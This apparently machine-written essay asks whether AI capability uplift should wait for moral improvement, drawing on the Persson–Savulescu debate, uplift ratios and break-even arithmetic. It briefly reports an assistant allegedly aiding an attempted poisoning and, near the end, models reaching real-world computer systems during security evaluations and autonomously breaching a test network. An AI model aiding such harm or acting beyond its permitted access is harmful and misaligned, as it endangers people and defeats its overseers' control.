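# Should capability uplift wait until value improvement can keep pace?

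## What capability uplift, value improvement and waiting mean

Capability uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. The same assistant can provide uplift to people with opposite aims. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a chat assistant at what dose an ingredient becomes toxic, in order to stay well below it, and a would-be poisoner asks the same question in order to go above it. Both get the same figure, and both can now do something they could not do before.

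AI already contributes to work like the researcher's. Cara (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working*, reported that a coronavirus vaccine University of Cambridge scientists developed with AI had passed a phase I trial, the small first test of a new medicine in people. There are also allegations that AI has contributed to harm. In October 2026 a grand jury indicted a woman from North Carolina for attempted murder by contaminating food, according to 24 Канал's *Чоловік показав ChatGPT своїй дружині* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Her husband has sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for its alleged part in the plan. According to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, this is the tenth homicide case in under two years in which someone has accused the chatbot of complicity.

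The idea that capability might have to wait for better values comes from bioethics. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu restate their 2008 argument that making people cleverer is dangerous unless people also become morally better, because it speeds up science, and science puts the means of mass killing into more hands. They had drugs, implants and genetic change in mind. The same question applies to AI assistants, which work differently.

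### Enhancement, values and uplift

Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention, reasoning or other thinking beyond a person's normal level. One common example is modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, that can also improve alertness and memory. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (Bostrom and Roache, 2008) lists it with Ritalin, which can help healthy adults concentrate, and with coffee, sleep and schooling, which hardly anyone objects to. The paper also shows that "normal" is hard to define. Someone who starts two standard deviations above the population average can lose one to a neurological disease and still be above average, yet curing the disease would count as therapy. Raising another person from two standard deviations below average to one below would count as enhancement, although that person would still have much less ability than the first had while ill. The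 line between therapy and enhancement matters little to the argument about waiting, because both increase what a person can do.

Moral enhancement leaves a person with morally better motives, judgement or conduct. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, considers only motives. On his account, people morally enhance themselves if they change themselves in a way that can reasonably be expected to give them better motives overall in future, even if one motive gets worse. Their conduct may not improve, since people with better motives can still do harm. Douglas's examples are weakening an aversion to certain racial groups and weakening an impulse to violent aggression, which he chose because such emotions interfere with good motives on any plausible moral theory. More sympathy is a less certain case, since it would improve a cold person but probably not someone whom sympathy already overwhelms.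 Moral enhancement by drugs, genetic change or other biological means is usually called moral bioenhancement.

Value improvement is a wider term, covering any change, by whatever means, that improves people's aims and their conduct towards others. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, feels sickened by his fellow protesters and impressed by the Jewish onlookers, and leaves with far less hatred. The change required no drug, and he did not intend to improve himself. If he also treats his Jewish neighbours better afterwards, that is value improvement in the full sense.

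Uplift concerns what a person can get done, regardless of any change in their mind or motives. Researchers use the word inconsistently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several competing uses. A RAND paper counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute tied the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The broad use suits the present question best because it covers both the vaccine researcher's gain and the poisoner's. A laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), supports this choice by treating an AI system's capability as value neutral until someone's intentions and actions make it risky.

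The most exact definition comes from work on harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools, such as search engines, already allow. They express it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people with the AI system, and H is the performance of people with only ordinary tools. A U of 1 means no uplift. If novices with web search solve 2 of 10 problems about a laboratory procedure, and novices with an assistant solve 6, then U is 3. If people with only ordinary tools solve nothing, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the system has made incapable people capable. But the ratio doesn't show the starting point. A rise in the success rate from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from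 19 to 95 per cent both give a U of 5, though only the second makes success likely.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want every such trial to test the AI system by itself. That allows a further ratio, for synergy:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

S exceeds 1 only when the person and the system together do better than either does alone. Suppose the assistant would have solved 7 of the 10 problems unaided. The novices still have an uplift of 3, but S is 6/7, so the novices made the assistant's results slightly worse. A person can therefore receive a great deal of uplift while contributing nothing, which is why philosophers disagree over whether AI assistance enhances anybody.

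### Whether AI assistance enhances the person

Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, count a technology as human enhancement if it improves some part of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives the person a capability that unenhanced humans lack. They distinguish enhancements from mere tools. A calculator, for example, multiplies long numbers for us without changing our own ability to do arithmetic. They suspect that most near-term AI help with decisions will be a tool in this sense rather than an enhancement.

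Erler and Müller do not want to leave such help out of the discussion, so they propose a broader category, intellectual augmentation. It covers any improvement in decision-making or mental performance, whether or not the person's own functioning changes. Enhancements in the strict sense are one part of it. The definition deliberately leaves the means open, so it includes both a brain implant that stimulates its owner's powers of attention and a headset that merely alerts its wearer when their mind wanders. Erler and Müller wrote before chat assistants were in wide use, and their examples are Siri, Alexa, diagnostic support for doctors and automated financial advice, but present-day assistants fit the category at least as well.

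Bostrom and Roache explain why the debate needs a line between internal enhancements and external aids. If enhancements can be external to the person, then glasses and a secretary who handles the paperwork both count, and "enhancement" means no more than "technology". But they add that anyone who draws the line has to show why it matters morally.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an object such as a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if it is reliably available, easy to consult and automatically trusted. On this view, known as the extended mind thesis, an assistant's reasoning might be its user's own. Erler and Müller apply the thesis to an imaginary man, Theodore, who carries a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice. They conclude that the case for treating the adviser's reasoning as Theodore's own is only as strong as the thesis,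 which remains controversial.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises the more practical difficulty that people who use a language model well do not meet the condition of automatic trust. They consult the model and check it, since accepting a system's output automatically is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. The paper prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's notion of "AI extenders", which does not require such trust. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes these as systems so tightly coupled with a person's thinking that removing them removes the added ability. Much then depends on how people use the system, and *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) reports Clowes's distinction between assistant AI, which the user deals with as a third party, extended AI, which the user relates to in the first person, and companion AI, which the user addresses as "you".

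In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the world champion of the board game Go, in four games out of five. An employee of its developer, DeepMind, placed the stones where the program recommended. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm asks whether this man had become enhanced. He then changes the story so that the man hardly knows the game and receives his moves through a hidden earpiece. To Lee Sedol, the man would look like the stronger player. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, his uplift would be very large but his synergy ratio would be exactly 1, because he would add nothing to the program's play.

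According to Nyholm, the man has in a sense become artificially intelligent, because AI lets him behave as if his intelligence were enhanced. Nyholm offers this account alongside the extended mind, and it covers highly independent systems, which fit the extended mind worst. Vold and Chalmers both doubt that such a system can be part of its user's mind, and Chalmers has suggested that ChatGPT may be too independent. Nyholm thinks either account could apply to organised groups as well as to individuals.

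Which account seems right depends on the test for enhancement. If it is enough that people can now act in ways that are good or have good effects, the man with the earpiece is enhanced. If an enhanced person must deserve praise for the result, he is not, because he showed no special effort or talent and made no sacrifice. Nyholm leans towards the test of praise. But praise doesn't matter to the question of waiting, because a poisoner who copies an assistant's instructions is dangerous even if he deserves no credit as a chemist. Persson and Savulescu worry about what people can do to one another, and people who only behave as if enhanced are enough to raise that worry. We can therefore ask their question about AI assistants without first deciding whether an assistant is part of its user's mind.

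### A drug and an assistant compared

The source of the help matters more for policy. A drug and an assistant might increase someone's abilities equally but give their suppliers very different means of control.

| | Cognition-enhancing drug | AI assistant on its developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside or outside the person | Inside | Outside |
| Withdrawable | Future doses only; a dose already taken has to wear off | Yes, at any moment, though users keep what they have learned |
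| Use visible to the supplier | No; the supplier sees at most a sale or prescription | Yes, if the developer monitors conversations |
| Able to refuse | No | Yes, but not reliably |
| Who controls supply | Regulators, drug companies and doctors | Mainly the developer |

Bostrom and Roache explain that regulators license medicines to treat diseases, so in 2008 every drug on the market with some promise as a cognitive enhancer had begun as a treatment for a disorder. Healthy people who wanted one had to find a sympathetic doctor or get it some other way. These controls all apply before a person takes the drug. Afterwards it works for a poisoner as well as for a researcher, and the manufacturer never learns what either of them used it to think about.

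An assistant's developer can learn this and act on it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and stresses that the company acted voluntarily, without legal guardrails. A developer may also fail to act. 24 Канал reports that the husband's lawsuit alleges OpenAI had no safeguard to stop his wife's conversations, even after her requests had become plainly suspicious.

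Losing an AI adviser may also affect people differently from coming off a drug. When a drug wears off, its user should return roughly to where they started. Erler and Müller discuss the fear that people who hand their reasoning to an AI adviser will lose the skill through lack of practice. If that happened, losing the adviser would leave them worse off than before they had it.

Most entries in the assistant's column stop being true once a developer publishes the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it privately. The developer then can't see how it is used or take it back, and users can retrain it until it no longer refuses. Its supply is harder to restrict than a drug's because files, unlike pills, don't run out.

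### Three meanings of "wait"

In its plainest sense, waiting means a halt, in which nobody gets more capability until people's values have improved enough. The bioethicist John Harris thought Persson and Savulescu were asking for this, because they had written that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and that cognitive enhancement adds to the badness "until effective means of moral enhancement are found and applied". The word "until" makes that reading plausible, but Persson and Savulescu reject it. They reply that "in one respect" allows for the good that science does, and that they wouldn't want to put cognitive enhancement on hold when it may be necessary for finding the means of moral enhancement in time. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, still think that a long delay follows from what Persson and Savulescu wrote, because the two call cognitive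 enhancement too risky without moral enhancement and admit that effective moral enhancement is far off. Applied to AI, a halt would keep new capabilities from vaccine researchers as well as poisoners. It would also require a way to measure people's values and a threshold for when they are good enough.

Under a tied pace, capability keeps growing, but only in step with value improvement. Persson and Savulescu come close to this when they ask why we cannot have both, with cognitive enhancement speeding up research and some of that research going into moral bioenhancement. Their tie is loose because they call for both efforts at once without specifying what should happen if one falls behind. For AI, a loose tie might require developers to spend a fixed share of their research on helping users judge and act better. A strict tie would make every increase in capability depend on a matching improvement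 in values. It would therefore need the same measure as a halt, and it would become a halt whenever values stopped improving.

The remaining possibility is conditional access, under which some people wait and others do not. Gordon and Ragonese propose two stages. At first, only scientists who work on moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement, after psychological profiling to screen out the most dangerous. Once moral enhancement is safe and effective, cognitive enhancement would become available to anyone who had already chosen to be morally enhanced. Both would be voluntary. The closest practice among AI developers is trusted access, in which a company gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. This requires less of people than Gordon and Ragonese's proposal, because the company screens applicants without trying to improve them. Under trusted access, the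 vaccine researcher could have the new capability immediately, and the would-be poisoner would go without it for as long as the company could tell the two apart.

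## Persson and Savulescu's argument, premise by premise

### A moral psychology for small groups

Persson and Savulescu's argument begins with human evolution. Savulescu and Persson (2012) explain in *Unfit for the future* that for most of the past 150,000 years people lived in close-knit groups with primitive tools, and that human moral psychology evolved to suit groups of about 150 at most. Members of these groups could affect only their immediate surroundings and the near future. People can now affect the whole planet and centuries to come, but their moral dispositions have hardly changed. Persson and Savulescu (2014) call this a "dangerous mismatch" in *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement*.

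Several habits of mind that served people well in small groups cause trouble in large ones. People sympathise with a few individuals who are close to them or resemble them, and they mistrust strangers. They care more about next month than about the next century. They feel responsible for harm they cause, less responsible for harm they fail to prevent, and less still when they are one of many people causing it. All of these habits make climate change hard to address. Billions of people each emit an undetectable amount of carbon dioxide, and most of the victims will be strangers in poorer countries or people not yet born. Savulescu and Persson don't expect democracy to solve the problem, because voters have the same biases. If each voter is even slightly more likely to be wrong than right about climate policy, the majority of a very large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

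This doesn't mean that people used to be kinder. Persson and Savulescu cite a statistic that one in three young men in pre-industrial societies died in a fight between men. They also cite Steven Pinker's calculation that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same proportion of the population as the wars of a typical tribal society. But they argue that weapons have become so much more powerful that one outbreak of violence could now wipe out all life on Earth.

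The mismatch explains climate change better than terrorism. Almost everyone cares too little about distant strangers, but hardly anyone wants to kill millions of them, so a shared psychology can't fully account for the few who do. The 2008 paper is mainly about those few, whom it calls a "morally corrupt minority". Its case against cognitive enhancement could therefore hold even if the evolutionary story were wrong.

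### The five claims

The 2008 paper sums up its case in five claims, which Harris (2010) quotes in full in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. In plain words they are:

1. Doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly allows a small group or even one person to harm millions, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons.
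3. Even if very few people are immoral enough to want to do this, a population as large as the Earth's is bound to include some of them, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse still by speeding it up, until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

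The claim that harming is easier than benefiting is largely empirical, though testing it requires some way of weighing harms against benefits. Harris rejects the claim outright. It matters for arguing that the bad effects of progress outweigh the good, but the conclusion that progress is worse in one respect doesn't depend on it. If a new technique in virology makes it easier to start a deadly pandemic, that counts against the technique even if it also leads to vaccines that save more lives.

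The claim about weapons is an empirical forecast that cognitive enhancement will speed up science and that faster science will give more people the means of mass killing. Persson and Savulescu write that a small number of states acquired the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons around the middle of the last century. They expect many more people, perhaps millions, to acquire the power to destroy life on Earth in this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia making a similar forecast. Harris is less sure that faster science adds to the danger, because it might also produce defences in time, such as a vaccine against an engineered strain of smallpox.

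AI assistance could shorten this chain. Cognitively enhanced scientists would still have to discover something before anyone could misuse it, whereas an AI assistant can give people existing knowledge they lack. More people could then have the means to do great harm, even if no one made a new discovery or became smarter.

The claim that some people will always be willing to use the weapons rests mostly on how many people there are, but also on a moral judgement. Persson and Savulescu mention two other ways to ensure that no such people exist: drastically reducing the human population, and mass genetic screening and selection. They reject both because they see no morally acceptable way to do either effectively. They don't list keeping the weapons away from most people, which would leave willing people unable to act. This is a serious gap because their argument treats moral enhancement as necessary,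 and it would not be necessary if restricting access could remove the danger. When Harris objected that stupidity and incompetence are dangerous too, Persson and Savulescu agreed, but replied that they had called moral enhancement necessary for removing the danger and had never called it sufficient.

The claim that moral enhancement is far off is another empirical forecast, which Persson and Savulescu use to estimate how long the danger will last. Harris agrees with the forecast but denies that the conclusion follows. One of his reasons is that the claim requires enough moral enhancement to *ensure* that nobody misuses such weapons. He argues that no human intervention can ensure safety, and by that standard the danger would never end.

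The conclusion that scientific progress is "in one respect" for the worse is a value judgement. It follows easily from the claims about weapons and willing people, because they describe a bad effect of scientific progress, and one bad effect is enough to make something worse in one respect. That also makes the conclusion weak. Cars, for example, are in one respect for the worse because people die in them. To argue for a policy, Persson and Savulescu must also judge how much weight the bad effect deserves, and they base that judgement on the worst thing that could happen.

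### Ultimate Harm

Persson and Savulescu define Ultimate Harm as making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. Their example is a superpower that uses its nuclear weapons to exterminate all sentient life. They add that nobody could provide a matching ultimate benefit, because nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will go on forever.

The definition is stricter than it may look. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not be Ultimate Harm, since the survivors and their descendants could still have good lives. Even human extinction would not qualify if other animals still had lives worth living. But Ultimate Harm could occur without any deaths, if the world's inhabitants survived but could never again have lives worth living.

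The five claims concern harm to millions of people, a much lower threshold than Ultimate Harm. Someone who killed millions with an engineered virus would confirm the claim about weapons without coming close to causing Ultimate Harm. Any argument that relies on the special badness of ending worthwhile life forever therefore needs evidence that individuals could do that. Evidence about smaller attacks, such as a poisoning by someone who asked an AI assistant about toxic doses, isn't enough.

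### The arithmetic of one willing person

A short calculation shows how the number of people with the means affects the danger. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that N people have the means to kill millions and that each of them is willing to do so with chance p, independently of the others. Any one person is unwilling with chance 1 − p, so all of them are unwilling with chance (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is willing is what remains:

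1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose first that p is one in 10 million, and then that better values have reduced it to one in 100 million.

| People with the means (N) | Chance of at least one willing person, p = 1 in 10 million | Chance of at least one willing person, p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | over 99.99% | 63% |

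The danger is negligible with a thousand people and close to certain with 100 million, even though nobody's character has changed. In this sense, a large population is "bound" to include someone willing. But the danger depends on how many people have the means, so a planet of eight billion people in which only a thousand could build such a weapon would belong in the top row.

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N, which is the expected number of willing people. Cutting p tenfold through better values therefore has the same effect as cutting N tenfold through narrower access. If 100 million people have the means, a society can bring the chance down to 63 per cent by making each person ten times less likely to be willing, or by letting only 10 million of them keep the means.

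Partial moral improvement achieves little once N is very large. With 100 million people and p at one in 10 million, the expected number of willing people is ten. Halving p reduces that number to five, but lowers the chance of at least one only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent would require cutting p roughly a thousandfold. Harris makes the same point without numbers. He notes that Persson and Savulescu write that a moral enhancement that reached everyone "could reduce" malevolence, while the danger they describe remains as long as one malevolent person is unaffected. On these figures he is right, but the same result also counts against partial restrictions on access. Taking the means away from half of the 100 million people would also leave the chance at 99.3 per cent.

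That result assumes that one willing person is enough for a catastrophe. But people who attempt mass killing may fail, through incompetence or because the police catch them. Suppose that only one willing person in a hundred would succeed. With 100 million people and p at one in 10 million, the chance of at least one success is then about 9.5 per cent. Halving p lowers it to about 4.9 per cent, so partial improvement reduces the risk almost in proportion. The pessimism about modest moral progress therefore holds only if attempts are likely to succeed, and it weakens as defences improve.

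Willingness is also unlikely to be independent, because people recruit one another. The people with the means are not a random sample of humanity either. If a weapon takes years of specialist training to build, the people who could build it have passed through universities and laboratories, where colleagues might notice something wrong. If AI assistance removes the need for training, it may change p as well as N, because the newcomers will not have been screened in this way. Nobody can say in advance whether they would be more or less dangerous on average.

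The arithmetic also helps explain why Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement to reach everybody. Suppose 100 million people have the means to cause catastrophic harm, ten of them are willing to do so, and all are offered a voluntary programme. If 99 million sign up but those ten decline, the programme improves almost everyone without reducing the danger. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that there are strong reasons to make moral enhancement compulsory if anyone ever develops a safe and effective form of it, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. They compared this with education and fluoride in the water. Harris replies that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admits that he might lack the courage to choose that way if the time came.

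In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu also defend a thought experiment about the God Machine, a computer that monitors every human mind. If someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, the machine changes that person's mind, but it allows lesser wrongs such as petty theft. The machine removes people's ability to commit atrocities without improving their motives, so in the formula it reduces N and leaves p unchanged. Persson and Savulescu doubt that such a machine will ever exist, but they think that preventing such terrible harm would justify the loss of freedom. That view commits them to taking other limits on dangerous abilities seriously.

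Savulescu and Persson come closer to a practical version of this when they write that only morally enlightened and adequately informed people should have the power to end worthwhile life. But they offer no scheme for taking that power away from anyone else, and they see almost no chance of reversing its spread. Their case for moral enhancement is strongest where access cannot be controlled, as may be true of knowledge that anyone can look up.

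### Whether they recommend waiting

Harris charges that Persson and Savulescu would put cognitive enhancement on hold, and he bases this partly on their word "until". He also cites a passage where they write that a few malevolent people are enough to create "an unacceptable increase of the risk of death and disaster", and that the only way to eliminate this risk is to pair cognitive enhancement with the moral enhancement of everyone. They also write that they have not tried to settle the balance between the good and bad respects of scientific progress, but Harris finds this disingenuous because they have just called the risk unacceptable.

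The passage gives Harris some support, since nobody should take a risk that really is unacceptable. But it describes what would be needed to *eliminate* the risk, and people often go ahead despite risks they can't eliminate. Persson and Savulescu recommend something more modest in the 2008 paper. If research into cognitive enhancement continues, as they expect, research into moral enhancement must accompany it. The two research programmes can run side by side from tomorrow, whereas a moral enhancement for all of humanity might take a century or never arrive.

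Other critics have overstated the paper's claim. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, attribute to Persson and Savulescu the view that there is "sufficient reason" not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. In their abstract, Persson and Savulescu claim only that there is "a reason", which stronger reasons could outweigh, and they grant that there are reasons on the other side. Gordon and Ragonese summarize the argument more carefully, writing that if moral enhancement is a long way off, there is "at least one good reason to consider opposing" further cognitive enhancement.

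The best evidence that Persson and Savulescu recommend waiting comes from passages Fenton quotes in *The perils of failing to enhance*. In one, they write that it will be "bad for us" if scientific knowledge keeps growing by traditional means, and even worse if biomedical enhancement accelerates that growth, without adding the qualifier "in one respect". In another, they allow that there may be important reasons against cognitive enhancement even if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, because the survival of humanity is at stake. Fenton accepts that they do not call for an end to science, but she finds it difficult not to read them as wanting to slow it down until moral enhancement is better understood.

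Persson and Savulescu support their caution by comparing scientific progress to a lottery. They write that it would be "almost crazy" to enter a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. They think further scientific advances are similar, adding a little to a quality of life that is already high while slightly raising the risk of death. Fenton answers that the gain is large for people who live with disease or crop failure.

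The lottery also proves less than it seems to. Since the gain is twice as likely as the loss, an ordinary expected-value calculation already says to refuse unless the prize is worth more than half of everything one has, so turning down a small prize requires no special fear of catastrophe. To justify refusing a prize large enough to make the expected value positive, Persson and Savulescu need a separate principle. In their reply to Fenton, they say that their argument relies on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. Someone who accepts that weighting may refuse a gamble that is good on average, but anyone else will want to know how large the benefits and risks actually are.

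Persson and Savulescu's position became stronger after the exchange with Fenton. They now speculate that technological development has been for the worse *all things considered* since about the middle of the twentieth century, when it first provided the means of causing Ultimate Harm. This claim holds only for as long as people can't handle those means in a morally responsible way, and it doesn't apply to earlier technology, going back to the Stone Age. In the article drawn from their book, they write more mildly that with the atomic bomb, continued progress was "no longer clearly to the overall advantage of humanity".

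In their 2012 article, Persson and Savulescu explicitly decline to recommend a halt to technological development, even though their stronger claim is that such development is now for the worse. A halt would leave existing weapons in place, along with the people willing to use them. It would also delay the search for moral bioenhancement, so they think it would hardly be coherent for them to recommend one. Fenton had already argued that this dependence on science creates a dilemma for them, because the research that might save humanity also adds to the danger.

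So Harris is wrong about what they recommend, although their wording made the mistake easy. He later softened his view of the disagreement. Persson and Savulescu quote his remark in *How to be Good* (2016) that he does not think the two sides are "so far apart". By then the dispute was mostly about whether moral bioenhancement threatens freedom and moral reasoning.

Persson and Savulescu's reply to Harris shows that they can't consistently hold back the cognitive enhancement that moral research needs. But it gives no reason to speed up a weapons laboratory, or to give the same help to everyone who asks for it. A policy that gave new capabilities to researchers working on moral enhancement or vaccines, and made other people wait, would be consistent with everything they say about the need for science.

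## Whether it is easier to harm than to benefit

Whether people should have to wait for a new capability depends partly on how much harm and how much good they would do with it. Persson and Savulescu's first premise is that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good, which suggests the harm will often be greater. Harris calls the premise "totally implausible", and the two sides have argued about it mostly through examples.

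### Shootings, rescues and vaccines

In 2007 Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris offers Flight 253 as a counterexample. In December 2009 a passenger tried to set off a bomb on the plane, which had 290 people on board and was about to land in Detroit. Another passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on him and probably saved nine times as many people as Cho had killed. Harris adds that someone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save as many, and that a government can approve money for famine relief in minutes.

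Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues depend on circumstances the rescuer can't choose. Schuringa could save 290 people only because someone else was about to kill them and he was sitting nearby. Most of their readers have a car and live in a crowded area, so on any day they could drive into a crowd and kill several people. Few drivers ever get the chance to save that many. One of Harris's own examples, Britain's 35 million doses of the flu drug Tamiflu, supports this reply, because the pandemic turned out to be mild and most of the doses stayed in storage.

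Charity is a harder case for the premise. Persson and Savulescu accept that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies, and they estimate that the same people could ordinarily kill a two-digit number. They reply that donors rely on global inequality and on agencies that other people built. They say a fair comparison would remove the laws and security measures that deter killers and add "harm agencies" that sell cheap ways of killing. That may be a fair way to compare human powers in the abstract, but people receive AI assistance in a world that has aid agencies and police forces and no harm agencies, so a policy on AI has to compare the powers people have in that world.

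Both sides also use smallpox as evidence. Harris cites an estimate that the disease killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, and argues that permanent prevention saves at least as many lives as the disease used to take. Persson and Savulescu point out that the World Health Organization's eradication programme took ten years, from 1967 to 1977, and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. They argue that a deliberate release of the virus could kill as many people much sooner, and would take less medical knowledge than discovering a vaccine. They are right about speed and skill, but their own figure of 300 million deaths in a century averages 3 million a year, and eradication keeps preventing deaths for as long as the virus stays away.

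### A house of cards

Persson and Savulescu also try to explain why harm should be easier. A human life needs many conditions at once, and removing any one of them can end it. They compare it to a house of cards, which needs all or most of its cards in place to stand and can fall when someone removes one.

Suppose a system has 100 essential parts, each with a 99 per cent chance of working all year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The system's maintainers have to keep all 100 parts working, while an attacker needs to break only one. Attackers can also choose among weapons. Persson and Savulescu argue that even if protecting people from smallpox became as easy as infecting them, killing would still be easier than saving, because smallpox vaccine does not protect against Ebola.

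How easily a system breaks depends partly on how people build it. Unlike a house of cards, many real systems have spare parts. If every part in the example has an equally reliable backup, a part fails only when both copies do, and the chance that the whole system lasts the year rises to 99 per cent. Backups protect better against accidents than against an attacker who can disable both copies at once.

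Their other argument is that killing someone harms her more than saving her life benefits her, even if the two are equally easy. A killer, they say, deprives the victim of all the future good in her life, whereas a rescuer supplies only one of the countless conditions for that good.

This argument conflicts with their own definition of benefiting someone, which is acting so that the person becomes better off than she would be without the action. Suppose a drowning woman will live another 40 years if someone pulls her out. The rescuer makes her better off by 40 years of life, which is what a killer would take from a healthy woman with 40 years ahead of her. Both women need food, air and medical care to live those years, and without them the killer would have had little to take. The rescuer can't claim credit for the help other people provide over those 40 years, but policymakers have to count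 all the years gained and can ignore who deserves credit for them.

The same mistake affects their exchange about a doomsday machine. Harris says that anyone who kills the machine's operator in time saves the world as quickly as the operator could have destroyed it. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescuer does less good than the operator would have done harm, because something else might destroy the world tomorrow. But if the world is likely to end tomorrow anyway, the operator would also have destroyed less. Persson and Savulescu are right that the destruction would be permanent and the rescue might not be, but that doesn't make the harm larger than the good of preventing it.

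Harris's remaining objection is that the premise relies on a moral distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it, which he is sure Savulescu rejects. Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. The premise is about how hard it is to harm or benefit people, and someone can accept it while thinking that letting a person die is as bad as killing them. They only need to deny that leaving people alone counts as benefiting them, since otherwise everyone could benefit millions of people by doing nothing.

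So a modest version of the premise holds. Chances to kill come more often than chances to rescue, and taking them usually requires less knowledge and less help from others. Little about policy follows from this alone, because the number of people who would misuse a capability matters as much as how easily they could do it. Almost every driver could attack a crowd, yet hardly any do, and most people think cars are worth having.

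### The break-even ratio

Let m be the share of an AI system's users who are malicious. Let b be the good that the average benign user does with the system, and h the harm that the average malicious user does with it, leaving out whatever each would have done anyway. The average net benefit per user is then:

(1 − m)b − mh

The harm cancels the benefit exactly when:

h / b = (1 − m) / m

If one user in a million is malicious, total harm outweighs total benefit only if the average malicious user does about a million times as much harm as the average benign user does good. Even if harming were a hundred times easier than benefiting, and malicious users therefore did a hundred times as much harm, the benefits would still be far larger.

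However, a small benefit to each user may not add up to much, even with a million benign users for every malicious one. Suppose that a system has 100 million users, 100 of them malicious, and that each benign user gains $10 a year from it. Suppose also that a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value US government agencies use. The harm cancels the benefit if the malicious users kill an average of one person each, or if one kills 100 people and the rest do no harm. The table gives the rate of attacks that would cancel the benefit at different values of b. All these figures are illustrative.

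| Benefit per user per year | Attacks that kill 1,000 people | Attacks that kill 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | One every 10 years | One every 10,000 years |
| $100 | One a year | One every 1,000 years |
| $1,000 | Ten a year | One every 100 years |

A useful system easily passes the test for attacks that kill a thousand people, because to fail, AI assistance would have to cause them so often that the world could hardly overlook it. For attacks that kill a million, whether the system is worth having depends on whether it adds a one in 100 or a one in 10,000 chance of an attack each year, and nobody can tell which from experience. Giving special weight to catastrophe, as Persson and Savulescu do, would lower the acceptable rate further.

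The formula also leaves out accidents, which can do damage without anyone being malicious. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world computer systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

Defence pulls in the other direction, because some benign users work on protecting everyone else. If their work prevents a fraction d of the harm that attacks would otherwise do, the break-even ratio becomes:

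h / b = (1 − m) / (m(1 − d))

If one user in a million is malicious, defenders who prevent 90 per cent of the harm raise the ratio from about 1 million to about 10 million. Much therefore depends on whether the same AI system helps attackers or defenders more.

### Attack and defence in computer security

Computer security offers the most direct recent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many of the recommended practices for defence.

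OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a UK cyber test, in all 12 attempts without human help (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026; Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
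|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

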